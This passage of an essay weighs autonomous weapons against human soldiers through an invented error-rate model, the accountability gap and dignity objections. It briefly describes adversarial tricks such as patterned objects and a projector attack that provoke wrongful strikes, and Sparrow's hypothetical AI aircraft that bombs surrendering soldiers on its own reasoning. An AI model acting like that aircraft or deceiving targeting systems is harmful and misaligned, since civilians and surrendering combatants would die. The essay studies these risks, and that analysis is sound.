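A defender of autonomous weapons might reply that the enemy is to blame for any death he deliberately provokes. That may often be true, but an argument based on the amount of harm has to count those deaths no matter who is to blame. When critics complained that error is built into AI systems, Heller answered that soldiers and ordinary weapons also err, and asked about the difference, "Does that matter to a dead civilian?" The same question applies to a civilian who dies because somebody tricked the machine.

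### When the machine's lead disappears

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much deception it takes to reverse the comparison. Each encounter is with a person or object that it is unlawful to attack, and the percentages are the share of encounters that end in a wrongful attack.

| | Soldiers | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Benign conditions | 5% | 1% |
| Under deception | 15% | 60% |

Let q be the share of encounters in which the enemy is trying to provoke an attack. The soldiers' overall rate, in per cent, is 5(1 − q) + 15q, which simplifies to 5 + 10q. The machine's rate is (1 − q) + 60q, or 1 + 59q. The two are equal when

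q = (5 − 1) / ((5 − 1) + (60 − 15)) = 4/49, or about 8 per cent.

The machine's advantage is four percentage points in a benign encounter, and its disadvantage is 45 points in a deceptive one. One deceptive encounter therefore cancels the advantage from about 11 benign ones.

| Share of encounters that are deceptive | Wrongful attacks by soldiers per 1,000 encounters | Wrongful attacks by the machine per 1,000 encounters |
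|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 10 |
| 2% | 52 | 22 |
| 5% | 55 | 40 |
| 8.2% | 58 | 58 |
| 20% | 70 | 128 |

Better performance in benign conditions moves the break-even point only slightly. If engineers cut the machine's error rate in those conditions from 1 per cent to zero, the machine would still lose its lead once 10 per cent of encounters were deceptive. If they instead halved its error rate under deception, from 60 to 30 per cent, it would keep its lead until 21 per cent of encounters were deceptive. A manufacturer who advertises ever higher accuracy on ordinary images may therefore be improving the less important error rate.

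The result depends on how much more often machines than soldiers make wrongful attacks when the enemy uses deception. If the machine, like the soldiers, makes wrongful attacks in only 15 per cent of deceptive encounters, it has the lower overall rate at every value of q below 100 per cent, and the objection fails. Supporting the objection requires evidence that machines are considerably easier to provoke into a wrongful attack, and that the enemy would use such tricks often enough to offset the machine's lower rate in other encounters.

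### Letting the enemy choose

So far, the model has assumed that q, the share of encounters that are deceptive, is the same for soldiers and machines. But an enemy who gains little from tricking soldiers may not bother, and may start once machines replace them.

Suppose each extra wrongful attack benefits the enemy by one unit. The first deceptions take almost no effort, because he uses the easiest opportunities first. The effort of staging one more, measured in the same units, rises by 0.05 for each percentage point of encounters he has already made deceptive. He stops when the effort of the next deception would equal its expected benefit.

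Against soldiers, a deception raises the chance of a wrongful attack from 5 to 15 per cent, so it is worth 0.10 units to the enemy, who stops when 2 per cent of encounters are deceptive. Against the machine, a deception raises the chance from 1 to 60 per cent, so it is worth 0.59 units, and the enemy continues until 11.8 per cent of encounters are deceptive.

| Invented case | Deceptive share against soldiers | Deceptive share against the machine | Soldiers' wrongful-attack rate | Machine's wrongful-attack rate |
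|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errs in 60% of deceptive encounters | 2% | 11.8% | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| The same machine, but deception costs twice as much | 1% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Machine errs in 15% of deceptive encounters, like the soldiers | 2% | 2.8% | 5.2% | 1.4% |

The first case shows how a study done in good faith could mislead an army. The army's analysts find that 2 per cent of encounters in past wars involved deception, and they test the machine with the same mix. They predict a wrongful-attack rate of 2.2 per cent, less than half the soldiers' 5.2 per cent. After the army deploys the machines, the enemy adapts and the rate rises to 8 per cent.

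In this model, the harm from deception grows with the square of the trick's effect. If a trick becomes twice as effective, the enemy uses it twice as often and each use causes twice as many extra wrongful attacks, so the total is four times as high. The exact relationship comes from the invented cost rule, but even without that rule, an enemy puts more effort into tricks that work better.

The model also assumes an enemy who wants the army to make wrongful attacks. If he values the civilians concerned, or if nobody would blame the army for their deaths, he may gain nothing by provoking such an attack. He will then concentrate on hiding his forces or causing friendly fire. The danger to civilians therefore depends on the opponent, and an army cannot find out what a future enemy wants by testing its own machine.

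### Soldiers fall for tricks too

In his 2023 article, Heller replies to the philosopher Robert Sparrow on perfidy, in which a fighter invites the enemy to believe that the law protects him, intending to betray that trust. The fighter might pretend to surrender or be wounded, or dress as a civilian. Sparrow argued that a machine would have to tell real intentions from feigned ones, which is much harder than recognising a white flag.

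Heller replies that people also find it hard to recognise perfidy. Fighters have feigned protected status for centuries, and he reasons that they would have stopped if soldiers could usually see through it, because the attempt often puts them in danger. A soldier who fakes surrender, for example, has to put down his weapon in front of armed opponents. Heller adds that soldiers can judge only by outward acts, such as reaching for the weapon again, and he sees no reason why a machine could not recognise that movement just as quickly. Like Arkin, he expects a machine to wait longer than a soldier before firing.

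Critics therefore have to show that machines handle deception worse than soldiers do, not just that deception exists. The machine's ability to wait is also a real advantage, since some tricks work by frightening people into shooting.

But perfidy mostly makes an attacker hold his fire against someone he could lawfully shoot. It causes missed targets and dead soldiers, whereas the humanitarian worry is about a machine that fires at someone who was never a target. Waiting would help little if the machine were confident in the wrong label from the start. Nobody has to expose himself to fire to use a patterned object, so the risk that limits feigned surrender would not limit its use.

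Heller admits that there is "no obvious way to compare" how well people and machines recognise perfidy, but then presumes that they do not differ much. That presumption fits badly with his later relational test, which puts the burden of proof on the state. Under that test, a lack of evidence about deception counts against using the weapon.

People also make serious mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a battle in the mountains, intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

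All of Ramos's sources agreed, but the decision was still wrong. He concludes that people should keep making the decision to kill in close ground combat, which he calls "adversarial, deceptive, nonlinear, and chaotic by design". The episode supports Heller's low opinion of human judgement at least as well as it supports Ramos's conclusion. Ramos also thinks that software might have flagged contradictions he missed, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

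Those settings also contain fewer civilians, so an enemy has fewer chances to provoke an attack on them. Tight limits on where a weapon operates therefore give some protection even against unforeseen tricks, although they do not prevent friendly fire.

### Do testing problems apply equally to people?

When critics doubted that tests could predict a machine's behaviour in battle, Heller replied that soldiers' training has the same limits. His reply works well for surprises that arise by chance. An unfamiliar type of vehicle can confuse both an infantryman and a machine, so critics cannot require only the machine to be prepared for everything.

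An enemy deliberately looks for ways that battle differs from testing, especially ones the army has not noticed. Identical machines are likely to share a fault. Soldiers have weaknesses too, but they differ in experience and can talk to one another, so a trick that works on one tired sentry may fail on the next.

Heller prefers "meaningful human certification", a phrase borrowed from M. L. Cummings, to human control during an attack. Before the battle, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the machine can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers. But the enemy can adapt after the certification, so the certificate describes only how the machine performs against an opponent who has not yet done so. Certifiers could reduce this weakness by hiring skilled people to deceive the machine, repeating the tests as enemies change their methods, and setting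 an expiry date for the certificate.

### The price of a trick and the speed of a repair

Tricks take effort, and a pattern that fools a network in a laboratory must also work in rain, from several angles and at a distance. A good trick may require detailed knowledge of the weapon, and the enemy may not know which sensors it carries or how its software combines them. In the model, doubling the effort needed for deception was enough to restore the machine's lead, so this reply could decide whether the objection succeeds.

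The cost may not always be high. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a cheap projector, a camera and a computer to make an AI system read a stop sign as a speed limit. Finding such a trick may still take rare skill, but once an expert has found one, other people can copy it. The enemy can also justify spending more to find a trick that works against thousands of identical weapons. The army can raise the cost by keeping the software secret and varying it between units, although the enemy may recover a copy to study from a weapon that crashes without exploding.

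Machines are also easier to correct than people. Heller notes that scientists have reduced bias in AI systems outside the military, and he thinks armies are much more likely to find ways to improve their weapons than their soldiers. Once engineers find a fix, they can send it to every machine, while each soldier has to learn about a new ruse and change old habits.

Amoroso and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no patches existed for manipulated inputs or poisoned data, because both exploit inherent weaknesses of deep learning. Even if there is still no general fix, engineers may be able to block a particular trick, and the army can withdraw the machines while they work. The reply therefore depends on engineers making repairs quickly enough, not on building a machine that nobody can fool.

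In the model's first case, the machine's wrongful-attack rate is 8 per cent while a trick works and returns to 1 per cent once engineers have blocked it, compared with 5.2 per cent for soldiers. If the number of encounters stays steady, the machine does better over the whole war as long as working tricks are in use less than about 60 per cent of the time. That is a generous margin, but civilians living near the fighting while a trick works would be safer with soldiers.

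The army also has to notice that something is wrong. A machine that has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier will record a successful strike on a troop carrier. Unless somebody investigates what it hit, the error will not appear in the army's figures, and engineers will have no reason to look for a fix. Fast updates help only an army that counts civilian deaths carefully and is willing to stop using the weapon when the count rises.

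## The objection that machines leave no one to answer for mistakes

When a soldier kills the wrong person, investigators can ask what he saw and why he fired, and a court can punish him if he committed a crime. Critics fear that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap, because an army may find nobody to hold responsible for the civilians a machine kills, even if it counts those deaths carefully. If this gap is a reason to reject the weapons, it may remain one even when machines make fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers.

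### Sparrow's three candidates

The best-known form of the objection comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially civilian deaths. An army that kills without anyone accepting responsibility treats its enemies "like vermin", he writes, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. As a practical matter, he adds, courts cannot prosecute war crimes without identifying a culprit.

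In Sparrow's test case, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or the attack may be meant to frighten other soldiers. A person who did this would face a war-crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when a machine does it.

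Sparrow first considers the programmers, who are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

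Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible when they do. Sparrow grants that the same reasoning may work for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them. Blaming the officer therefore becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous.

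Sparrow argues that the machine itself cannot be held responsible either, because responsibility requires the capacity to be punished, and punishment requires suffering that other people would take seriously. Taking away a robot's privileges would not satisfy a victim's family. If a machine could suffer in the right way, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk.

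Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to be held responsible. He notes that a child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height, so a low error rate would not answer his objection. He concludes that using the machines is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

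The objection is weakest where it argues against blaming the commander. Courts punish adults who send children to fight. In 2012, the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting and using child soldiers, which he controlled regardless of what each child then did. An officer could likewise be held responsible for deploying a machine, even if the officer did not choose its targets.

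Other philosophers have tried to fill the gap in similar ways. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, as a condition of holding a prestigious post. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve the problem. Advance agreement could justify dismissing an officer after a disaster, but it could hardly justify imprisoning one, because signing a contract does not make anyone guilty of a crime.

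Sparrow's argument is also limited to machines that act for reasons of their own, and he wrote that the autonomous weapons of his day were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A loitering munition that dives at whatever matches its target profile has no reasons of its own either, so by his account the officer who launches it is responsible, as with artillery. The argument that no one is responsible for such a weapon's mistakes has to be based on the law instead.

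### Why an unforeseen killing is not a war crime

A crime normally requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires "intent and knowledge" unless it provides otherwise. Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that people intend a result under the statute if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Other international courts have also convicted people for recklessness, which means knowing of a risk and accepting it. Failing to notice a danger is generally not enough for a conviction.

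Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, separates easy cases from hard ones. A programmer who designs a weapon to massacre villagers is a war criminal, and so is an officer who recklessly releases a weapon into a city knowing that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers. In a hard case, an autonomous vessel patrolling for enemy warships torpedoes a cruise ship, although nobody wanted this or knowingly ran the risk. The attack is a serious violation of international humanitarian law, but no person has committed a war crime.

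Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), published with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues for a ban on autonomous weapons because no one would answer for their mistakes. It examines command responsibility, the doctrine under which superiors are guilty if they knew or had reason to know of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. The doctrine fits machines badly because a robot cannot form criminal intent, so it commits no crime for the commander to prevent. Nobody can punish a robot, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it.

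The commander may also have had no warning. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful attack would put a commander on notice about that robot only, or about every robot with the same software. The second seems more sensible, since copies of a machine tend to share its faults. If courts agreed, commanders would find it hard to claim they didn't know the risk after the first unlawful attack, though this would not help the victims of that attack.

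Victims who sue for damages face other barriers. In the United States, the armed forces are immune from lawsuits over wartime combat, and manufacturers are largely protected when they build a weapon to the government's specifications. Human Rights Watch concludes that individuals would usually escape criminal and civil liability, although it concedes that responsibility could be assigned to the state "relatively easily". Much of this also applies to existing weapons. The same immunity would block a lawsuit by a family whose house an American pilot bombed by mistake.

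### The soldier who makes an honest mistake

Heller builds his reply on that similarity. He accepts that some killings by autonomous weapons will leave nobody to prosecute, but argues that this counts against the weapons only if the accountability gap is larger than the one for soldiers. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance, honestly believing it is a tank, has committed no war crime. Nor has a drone operator who attacks mourners at a funeral after mistaking them for Taliban fighters, or a soldier who shoots a child after mistaking a stuffed toy for a grenade. Heller says this is true even if the mistake was grossly negligent, because an honest mistake rules out intent, knowledge and recklessness.

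Critics also expect officers, programmers and manufacturers to blame one another, which lawyers call the problem of "many hands". Heller replies that anyone who deliberately orders or programs a crime will probably leave traces in the machine's records. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of Naser Orić that prosecutors of a commander need only show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control, without identifying them individually.

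Heller even suggests that having more people involved could help prosecutors, since one of them may have known of the danger. He imagines a weapon that kills police because it cannot tell their uniforms from military ones. The officer who activated it did not know about this flaw, but the programmer did, and Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This example is doubtful because aiding a crime normally requires that somebody committed one, and the officer did not.

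His main point about honest mistakes is sound, but whether the gap is "larger" depends on how one measures it. The following figures are invented and cover 1,000 attacks by soldiers and 1,000 by machines.

| | Wrongful attacks | Someone committed a crime | Nobody committed a crime | Share with nobody to prosecute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 50 | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| Machines | 20 | 2 | 18 | 90% |

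Heller asks whether machines or soldiers make unaccountable errors more often. Machines do better by this measure, with 18 such attacks compared with 40 for soldiers. But a family bereaved by a machine is half as likely to see anyone prosecuted, because using machines eliminates many of the soldiers' deliberate crimes, which courts can punish, and leaves mostly accidents. It would be odd to prefer soldiers for this reason, since their higher prosecution rate comes from committing more murders.

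The number of unaccountable killings is therefore the better measure if the aim is to protect civilians. Heller's reply depends on the machines making fewer errors. If an enemy learned to deceive the machines and their wrongful attacks rose to 80, almost all unforeseen, the accountability gap would be larger by either measure.

### A gap that lawmakers could narrow

In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Marta Bo accepts that soldiers' mistakes already go largely unpunished, but denies that this is inevitable. War-crimes law mainly targets intended harm, governments have shown little will to pursue unintended harm, and many people assume that some mistakes are unavoidable. Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, thinks the word "mistake" can hide systemic failures.

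She quotes an account by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan of how this happens in air strikes. The analyst who estimates civilian casualties may feel that the commander pushed for a low figure. The commander believes that the estimate was sound and that the strike was within the permitted limits. Both can attribute the deaths to poor intelligence, so nobody feels to blame.

Software adds more people to this chain, including those who label the training data, choose the target profiles and test the system. Bo argues that human and machine errors are too entangled to compare cleanly. Blame may not be spread as widely as control. She cites research on aviation accidents in which responsibility still centered on the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Courts could likewise punish the operator nearest to the weapon for a fault built in years earlier.

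Bo predicts that criminal law will shift its focus from intended harm towards risks that people knew about, and from acts towards failures to supervise. When she wrote, no court had yet tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

Her argument does not refute Heller's comparison. If lawmakers made it easier to punish people for taking unjustified risks, they would presumably do so for soldiers as well, and both gaps could shrink. The gap might even shrink more for machines. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint has a second to decide, and a court will hesitate to call his mistake reckless. The people who approve an autonomous weapon have months, test reports and legal advice, which gives prosecutors more evidence of what they knew. But this helps only if someone with the power to act learns of the fault. If the tester knows about it and the commander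 does not, both may escape punishment because of the chain that Bo describes.

Crootof warns against extending criminal law to cover negligence. Lethal accidents are common in war, so almost every commander would become a war criminal, and "if everyone is a criminal, no one is." Prosecutors would choose cases for political reasons or bring none. She also sees no good reason to prosecute an officer for carelessness with an autonomous weapon but not for equal carelessness with a bomb.

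### Making the state pay

Crootof would rather hold states liable. Her model is tort law, under which people who injure others must compensate them, whether or not they committed a crime. She proposes a category of "war torts", serious violations of international humanitarian law for which the state must pay. For autonomous weapons, she wants strict liability, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless.

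Legal systems often apply strict liability to activities that are useful but dangerous even when people take care, such as keeping wild animals. If a state had tested its weapon properly and the weapon still killed the wrong people, the state would owe nothing under a negligence rule. Strict liability would make it pay anyway, which gives it a reason to use the weapon less often as well as more carefully. The state also chooses and buys the weapons, and it has enough money to compensate the victims.

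This would build on existing law. States already owe reparation for violations of IHL by their armed forces, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons have reaffirmed that this covers AI, as Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) notes. Landmines, which nobody aims, also provide a precedent. According to Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?*, a claims commission awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from landmines in its war with Eritrea. The commission held Eritrea responsible even though nobody oversaw the mines after they were laid.

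Governments seem more willing to pay than to accept blame. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States eventually agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. It never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone. Crootof thinks states might accept liability more readily if it did not label them criminals. The *Vincennes* case also supports Heller, since people decided to fire and still nobody answered for it in court.

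A rule that made states pay only for errors by autonomous weapons could lead armies to use soldiers even when soldiers kill more civilians. Suppose soldiers make five wrongful attacks in every 100 and a machine makes one, and the state must pay $1 million for the machine's error but nothing for the soldiers'. An army that wanted to save money would send the soldiers.

Crootof's later proposal avoids this problem. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) argues that the law of armed conflict has a "built-in accountability gap", because nobody is liable for civilian deaths that are unintended and lawful, however many there are. She would make states pay for civilian harm caused with any weapon, whether or not the act was lawful. An army would then save money by using human soldiers or autonomous weapons, whichever harmed fewer civilians.

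The difficulty is getting states to agree. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and the special tribunal Crootof suggests would require a treaty. The countries with the most advanced weapons would have to pay the most.

### What accountability is for

Whether fewer errors can make up for less accountability depends on what accountability is meant to achieve. Human Rights Watch gives priority to punishing wrongdoers, which shows victims that their lives mattered and places the blame on individuals rather than on a whole people. A lower error rate does nothing for families who have already lost someone. But punishment is fair only if somebody did wrong, and convicting an officer for an unforeseeable accident to satisfy the victims would be a second injustice. The goal of punishing wrongdoers therefore gives little reason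 to prefer soldiers to machines if the soldiers make more honest mistakes.

Holding people accountable can help keep a weapon's error rate low. A machine cannot fear punishment, but the people who build, test and deploy it can, which gives them a reason to be careful. Suppose a weapon makes very few mistakes in trials, while its manufacturer is still trying to win a contract. Later the software changes, the war moves to a city and commanders begin to stretch the limits on the weapon's use. If nobody faces consequences when it kills civilians, nobody has a strong reason to pay for new tests. The lack of accountability may then raise the error rate, even though a low error rate was supposed to excuse that lack.

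Compensation is the purpose of accountability that is easiest to reconcile with autonomous weapons, because a state can pay a family without knowing whether a programmer, a sensor or an officer was at fault. If the weapons made fewer errors than soldiers do, fewer families would need compensation. The United States already makes voluntary payments for harm done by its troops, including about $32 million in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. Human Rights Watch objects that money is no substitute for justice, which is true, but many victims of soldiers' mistakes now receive neither one.

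Accountability can also help an army learn from failure. Human witnesses may forget or lie to protect a friend, and Heller cites research suggesting that logs and digital trails could help investigators. But Crootof points out that it may be impossible to reconstruct why a complex system acted as it did, especially if it uses neural networks. A log may show that the weapon identified a bus as a troop carrier without showing why. Blaming the wrong person makes learning harder still, because an army that dismisses the operator may believe it has solved the problem and leave the faulty software in every other weapon.

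### "My decision and my responsibility"

Ramos, whose platoon fired on the wrong location in Afghanistan in 2009, shows a kind of accountability that criminal law does not cover. Two Rangers were wounded; one was shot, and the other nearly lost his eyesight to a ricochet. Ramos recalls a panicked radio call, after which he immediately told his commander that it "was my decision and my responsibility". He had honestly believed he was ordering fire on the enemy, so by Heller's account of the law he had committed no war crime. He still took responsibility, and he could explain what he had been told, whom he had trusted and why he gave the order.

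This is close to what Sparrow thinks the living owe the dead. Heller's reply does not fully answer this point, because a soldier who has committed no crime can still answer morally for what he did. Human control makes that possible but does not guarantee it. Ramos was unusually frank, whereas in the strikes that Hathaway and Khan describe, people made the decisions and everyone blamed someone else.

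The officer who activates an autonomous weapon could say what Ramos said, and could explain the choice of weapon, area and time. But if the weapon then killed a farmer, the officer might be unable to tell the farmer's family why it had targeted him. An army could reduce that difference by naming one officer to answer for each activation, and by recording before the launch why that officer believed the weapon would be safe to use there.

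## The objection that soldiers and machines should not be compared at all

Some critics would want to ban autonomous weapons even if they made fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers, including against a cunning enemy, and a named officer answered for each wrongful attack. These critics think that killing by machine violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is, or that the laws of war require a kind of judgement that no machine can exercise.

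### A decision made afresh

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, was the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings. In a 2013 report to the UN, he wrote that there could even be an obligation to use machines if they complied with IHL better than people. But in a later essay, which Heller quotes, he wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision whether to use force", even if it is more accurate than a person. He argued that a human being should "decide afresh" each time, because otherwise killing becomes a mechanical process. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns concludes that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy even if machines surpass people at targeting and save lives.

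Under Heyns's demand, even an enemy soldier whom the law allows an army to kill has a claim to have a person consider his death before it happens. An error rate counts only the people a weapon should not have attacked, so improving the machine's accuracy does nothing to meet that demand.

Others reach the same conclusion for different reasons. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer object that the machine reduces its victim to a "data point". *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* starts from ubuntu, a southern African ethic that ties each person's humanity to other people's, and concludes that letting robots decide who lives or dies is an affront to dignity.

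Heller doubts that soldiers give killing this kind of thought. In a firefight most of them want to survive, and one drone pilot described remote combat as "like a video game". A defender of Heyns can answer that a soldier who kills thoughtlessly has failed in a duty that a machine cannot have. Even so, a human decision does not guarantee victims the consideration that Heyns thinks they are owed.

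Some critics argue from the victim's perspective. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen cites evidence from Yemen that people suffer more from the prospect of being killed by a drone than by a soldier. But people piloted those drones, and Heller points out that someone under a falling bomb cannot know whether a person or a machine released it. He adds that a victim might prefer the machine, because it feels no racial hatred and is not ignoring a plea for mercy.

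### Whose decision is it?

Heller's main reply is that autonomous weapons do not decide anything. They carry out targeting rules that people gave them, so when such a weapon kills, the people who chose the class of targets have decided to kill. If he is right, critics who picture a robot choosing its victims are treating a tool as a person.

In 2018 the ICRC made a more careful version of the objection, arguing that the person who activates the weapon does not form an intention about each specific attack. Heller answers with older weapons and tactics that few people have thought unethical. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. In "reconnaissance by fire", soldiers shoot at a suspected position to see whether anyone moves or shoots back. In both cases the attacker does not know exactly who is there.

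Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that the AI weapons that worry critics use much broader criteria and act with much more autonomy than a torpedo. They also distinguish knowing a target's characteristics from understanding what it means to kill a person. A soldier who fires blindly into a wood still understands that. Schwarz and Renic doubt that programming a machine in advance is the same as deciding in the moment.

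Heller shows that a person has made a decision, but not that anyone has made a new decision about the man the weapon kills three hours later. His examples still create a problem for Heyns, because nobody makes a new decision about each person under an artillery barrage. Either barrages violate dignity too, or Heyns needs a reason to exempt them. The understanding that Schwarz and Renic describe is not a sufficient reason by itself, because the officer who activates an autonomous weapon also understands what killing is.

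The remaining difference is how far ahead the officer decides and how little he knows about the eventual target. A weapon that attacks vehicles on one road for ten minutes may differ little from a barrage in this way, but one that searches a city for targets for a week differs a great deal. The argument is therefore a stronger case for tight limits on time and place than against every autonomous weapon. It does not apply to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, because missiles carry no people.

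### Respect for an enemy

Robert Sparrow first wrote about who could be held responsible for a robot's crimes, and later turned to dignity. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he grants that machines might distinguish lawful from unlawful targets more reliably than people in some restricted settings, such as operations against tanks, ships or aircraft in a defined area. He still thinks using them would be wrong.

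He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that people owe each other respect even in war. Whatever one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject", which requires a relationship between the two people even when one is trying to kill the other. That relationship is missing when a robot does the killing.

Sparrow sees the weakness in this objection. If a robot is not a moral agent, it looks more like a tool, and the relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. A missile officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know whom he will kill either. If he can still respect those people, Sparrow sees no reason why he could not do so when launching an autonomous weapon.

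Sparrow therefore falls back on what using a robot to kill expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. Convention partly determines what counts as contempt. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and takes it to mean that most people already regard such killing as treating human beings like vermin. He admits that a case resting on convention is "(much) weaker" than critics might like, but thinks it is enough to justify a treaty ban.

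*Robots and Respect* (2016), a published response to Sparrow's paper of the same title, calls his distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Sparrow's reading of the survey is also open to doubt. People may dislike killer robots because they expect them to shoot the wrong people, in which case evidence of a low error rate might change their minds. Showing that the hostility is about respect would require a survey in which respondents were told to assume that the robots kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. If most still objected, Sparrow's case would be much stronger.

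### An answer to the civilians

Heller says arguments like these cannot be rebutted, because one either accepts or rejects the premise that avoiding dehumanisation matters more than avoiding mistaken killings. But he considers it ethically problematic to refuse a weapon that would kill fewer civilians, and holds that anyone who does so owes a justification to the civilians who would die as a result.

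In a hypothetical war, soldiers would kill 500 enemy fighters and 50 civilians, while machines would kill the same 500 fighters and 20 civilians. Refusing the machines would mean 30 more civilian deaths, but a person would have made the decision behind every death. Those 30 civilians could reasonably ask why they should die to change how other people are killed.

A defender of the dignity argument can answer that some acts are wrong even when they save lives. An army may not mutilate corpses to frighten the enemy into surrendering, for example, even if that would shorten the war. But hardly anyone doubts that mutilation is degrading, whereas the dispute here is about whether autonomous weapons are.

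Sparrow argues instead that the standard for protecting innocent people may be perfection, not the average soldier's record. If soldiers typically kill three civilians for every ten combatants, that does not excuse someone who deliberately or negligently kills two. This is true, but the argument is less convincing for honest mistakes, which no army has ever eliminated. Sparrow himself says that people seldom achieve perfect compliance.

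Sparrow also considers whether civilians' own preferences could justify using autonomous weapons. The historian Brian Williams has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Civilians might similarly prefer autonomous weapons to badly trained young soldiers. Sparrow replies that such consent is coerced, because the attacker offers people a choice between two threats to their lives.

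Sparrow is right that the civilians' preference does not give anyone permission to attack. But an army that is going to attack anyway must choose how, and the civilians at risk have a strong claim to be heard on that choice. Sparrow himself finds it unsettling that critics who speak for these civilians might ignore what they want.

A less absolute position gives dignity some weight but allows other considerations to outweigh it. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, but in a passage that Heller quotes, they say that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might very well override this objection. This position is easier to defend to the civilians than an absolute rule, but it makes the error rate matter again.

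### Judgement and the "machine logic" of the law

The argument from judgement is about what it means to obey the law. Bo quotes the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock, who says that asking whether military AI can comply with the law better than people "erroneously equates the output of algorithms with human judgment". In Bo's view, distinction and proportionality require someone to evaluate a situation in context, which is more than sorting objects into classes. Schwarz and Renic add that the laws of war are based on the assumption that agents are human and have human flaws. They say that critics see no sense in judging people and machines by the same standards of effectiveness.

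The objection could mean that machines without judgement will attack the wrong people, which is a prediction. It could also mean that a machine without judgement has not complied with the law even when it gets the right answer. The second claim has some merit. A commander who tosses a coin to decide whether a strike is proportionate has neglected his duty to take precautions, even if the strike harms no civilians.

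But an officer can make the required assessment before activating a weapon, provided that the limits on its use are tight enough. The example of the coin-tossing commander therefore only counts against uses that leave the assessment to software. It is also still possible to compare how many civilians soldiers and machines kill, so if "complies better" is the wrong phrase for a machine, Heller could say "kills fewer civilians" and keep most of his argument.

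In his 2025 reply, Heller says that IHL has a "machine logic". It uses paired categories, such as combatant and civilian or fighting and surrendering, and usually assigns people to one or the other by what they visibly do. Heller thinks this is why soldiers can follow the law at all, since people are bad at reading each other's minds. He complains that his critics assert the need for human judgement without explaining why the law always requires it.

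Sparrow points out that in some countries men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and that a decommissioned tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. Understanding these scenes does not require reading minds, but a camera that correctly identifies the rifle or the tank has not necessarily identified a lawful target. Heller shows that the law seldom depends on what a person is thinking, but he does not show that an image is enough to establish what the person is doing.

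The machine logic is also poorly suited to judging proportionality, as Heller largely accepts. There is no common unit for comparing damage to vital civilian infrastructure with the destruction of a tank and its four soldiers. He points to easier cases, such as an attack on a target as valuable as Osama bin Laden, where only massive civilian harm would be excessive, but a person still has to decide how valuable the target is.

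### A soldier who surrenders

Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". According to the ICRC's commentary, soldiers on land usually surrender by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, or by waving a white flag as they leave their shelter. Aircrews waggle their aircraft's wings and open the cockpit if they can, and a ship stops firing and lowers its flag.

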